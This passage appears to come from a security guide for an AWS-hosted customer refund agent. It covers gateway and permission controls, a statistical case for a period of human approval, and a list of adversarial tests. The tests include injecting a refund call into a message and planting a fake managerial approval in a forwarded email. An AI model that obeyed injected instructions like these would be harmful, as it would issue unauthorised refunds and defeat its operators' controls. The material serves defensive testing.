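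| Recommendation | Kind | The retailer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Let the runtime accept calls only from the gateway | Product fact from AWS | Yes, then test it |
| Replace the roles that setup tools create | Product fact from AWS, consistent with Unit 42's finding | Yes, before launch |
| Use OAuth sign-in with the managed harness | Product fact: with AWS's own request signatures, tools don't receive the customer's identity | Yes |
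| Give the agent a narrow identity of its own | Practice that OWASP and the agencies support | Yes |
| Apply the customer's permissions when retrieving records | Practice that AWS and SANS authors support | Yes |
| Search messages for suspicious phrases | Practice with some outside support but obvious gaps | Flag messages, don't reject them |
| Have a person approve actions at first | Supported practice, but its length is a risk choice | Yes, for at least two weeks |
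| Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Risk choice | Reduce the agent's job first |

In practice, the last row comes first. Many refunds don't need a conversation. If an order is less than 30 days old, costs under $100 and hasn't already had a refund, an ordinary web form can return the money to the original card. If the form handles 1,400 of the 2,000 daily requests, the agent gets the other 600, such as requests about parcels that arrived with one item missing.

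The remaining job may not count as low-risk. A refund of up to $100 to the original card, with a daily limit, can't do much damage by itself, but the agent reads names and addresses, so a strict reading of the agencies' advice would still rule the job out. The retailer might reasonably go ahead, as long as a named manager accepts the risk in writing and gives the reasons.

AWS advises customers to start with an agent that suggests actions for a person to approve, and to expand its freedom "based on evidence". It doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, but the retailer can work this out. Suppose the agent proposes 50 refunds a day for two weeks and staff check all 700, which takes them 100 minutes a day. If they find no mistakes, the highest error rate $p$ that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, satisfies

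$$(1-p)^{700} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{700} \approx 0.43\%.$$

At that rate, two or three of the 600 refunds a day would be wrong, costing the retailer at most about $260. Checking all 600 would take 20 hours a day, or $500 at $25 an hour, so letting the agent act alone is cheaper even on the pessimistic estimate. If the limit were $1,000 instead of $100, the possible loss would be about $2,600 a day and checking would be worth the $500.

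This calculation assumes that the next 600 customers resemble the first 700. They may not, because fraudsters share what works, and some will notice that refunds now arrive within seconds. The retailer should keep checking a random sample after launch and bring back full approval if the error rate rises.

### Tests before relying on a control

The retailer should run these tests with dummy customers and cards, and somebody who didn't build the agent should run them:

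1. Call the runtime directly instead of through the gateway, then try to reach the payment system from the agent's machine. Both attempts should fail.
2. Sign in as one test customer and use another's session number. The retailer's software should refuse.
3. Send a message that contains a ready-made refund call in place of ordinary text. The refund tool should receive nothing.
4. Switch off the service that supplies each customer's daily total. Refunds should stop.
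5. Disable the agent in the middle of a task and time how long its calls keep working.
6. Pick one of last week's refunds at random and give a colleague an hour to find out who requested it, what the agent had read and which rule allowed it.
7. Send ten $90 refund requests for the same customer at the same moment. With a $300 daily limit, no more than three should succeed.

The last test, which checks the atomic reservation in the refund service, matters even if the retailer uses Dogwood's running totals. InfoQ (2026) describes AWS's own example, in which a Dogwood policy that adds up only completed transfers can let through three simultaneous transfers of $2,000, so the policy has to count requests instead.

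A timing fault may appear only occasionally, so one successful run is weak evidence that the fault is absent. If the fault lets an extra refund through in 1% of attempts, a test of 100 attempts has a 37% chance of missing it, and a test of 300 has about a 5% chance. A fixed rule such as the $100 limit needs far fewer repetitions because the same request always gets the same answer.

The retailer should repeat its tests of the model and try many versions of each. The cyber agencies warn that small changes in wording can alter the results of security evaluations. An agent that ignores "a manager has approved this" may obey the same claim in a forwarded email. Even if the test results are good, the retailer still needs the limits.

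To measure lock-in, the retailer can also save a few hundred real requests along with AWS's decisions on them, change the names specific to AgentCore, and check the requests against the same rules in a Cedar engine on its own computer. The rules are portable if an engineer can do this in a day and the decisions match. If it takes a month, the retailer should count the engineer's pay for that month as part of the cost of AWS's gateway.
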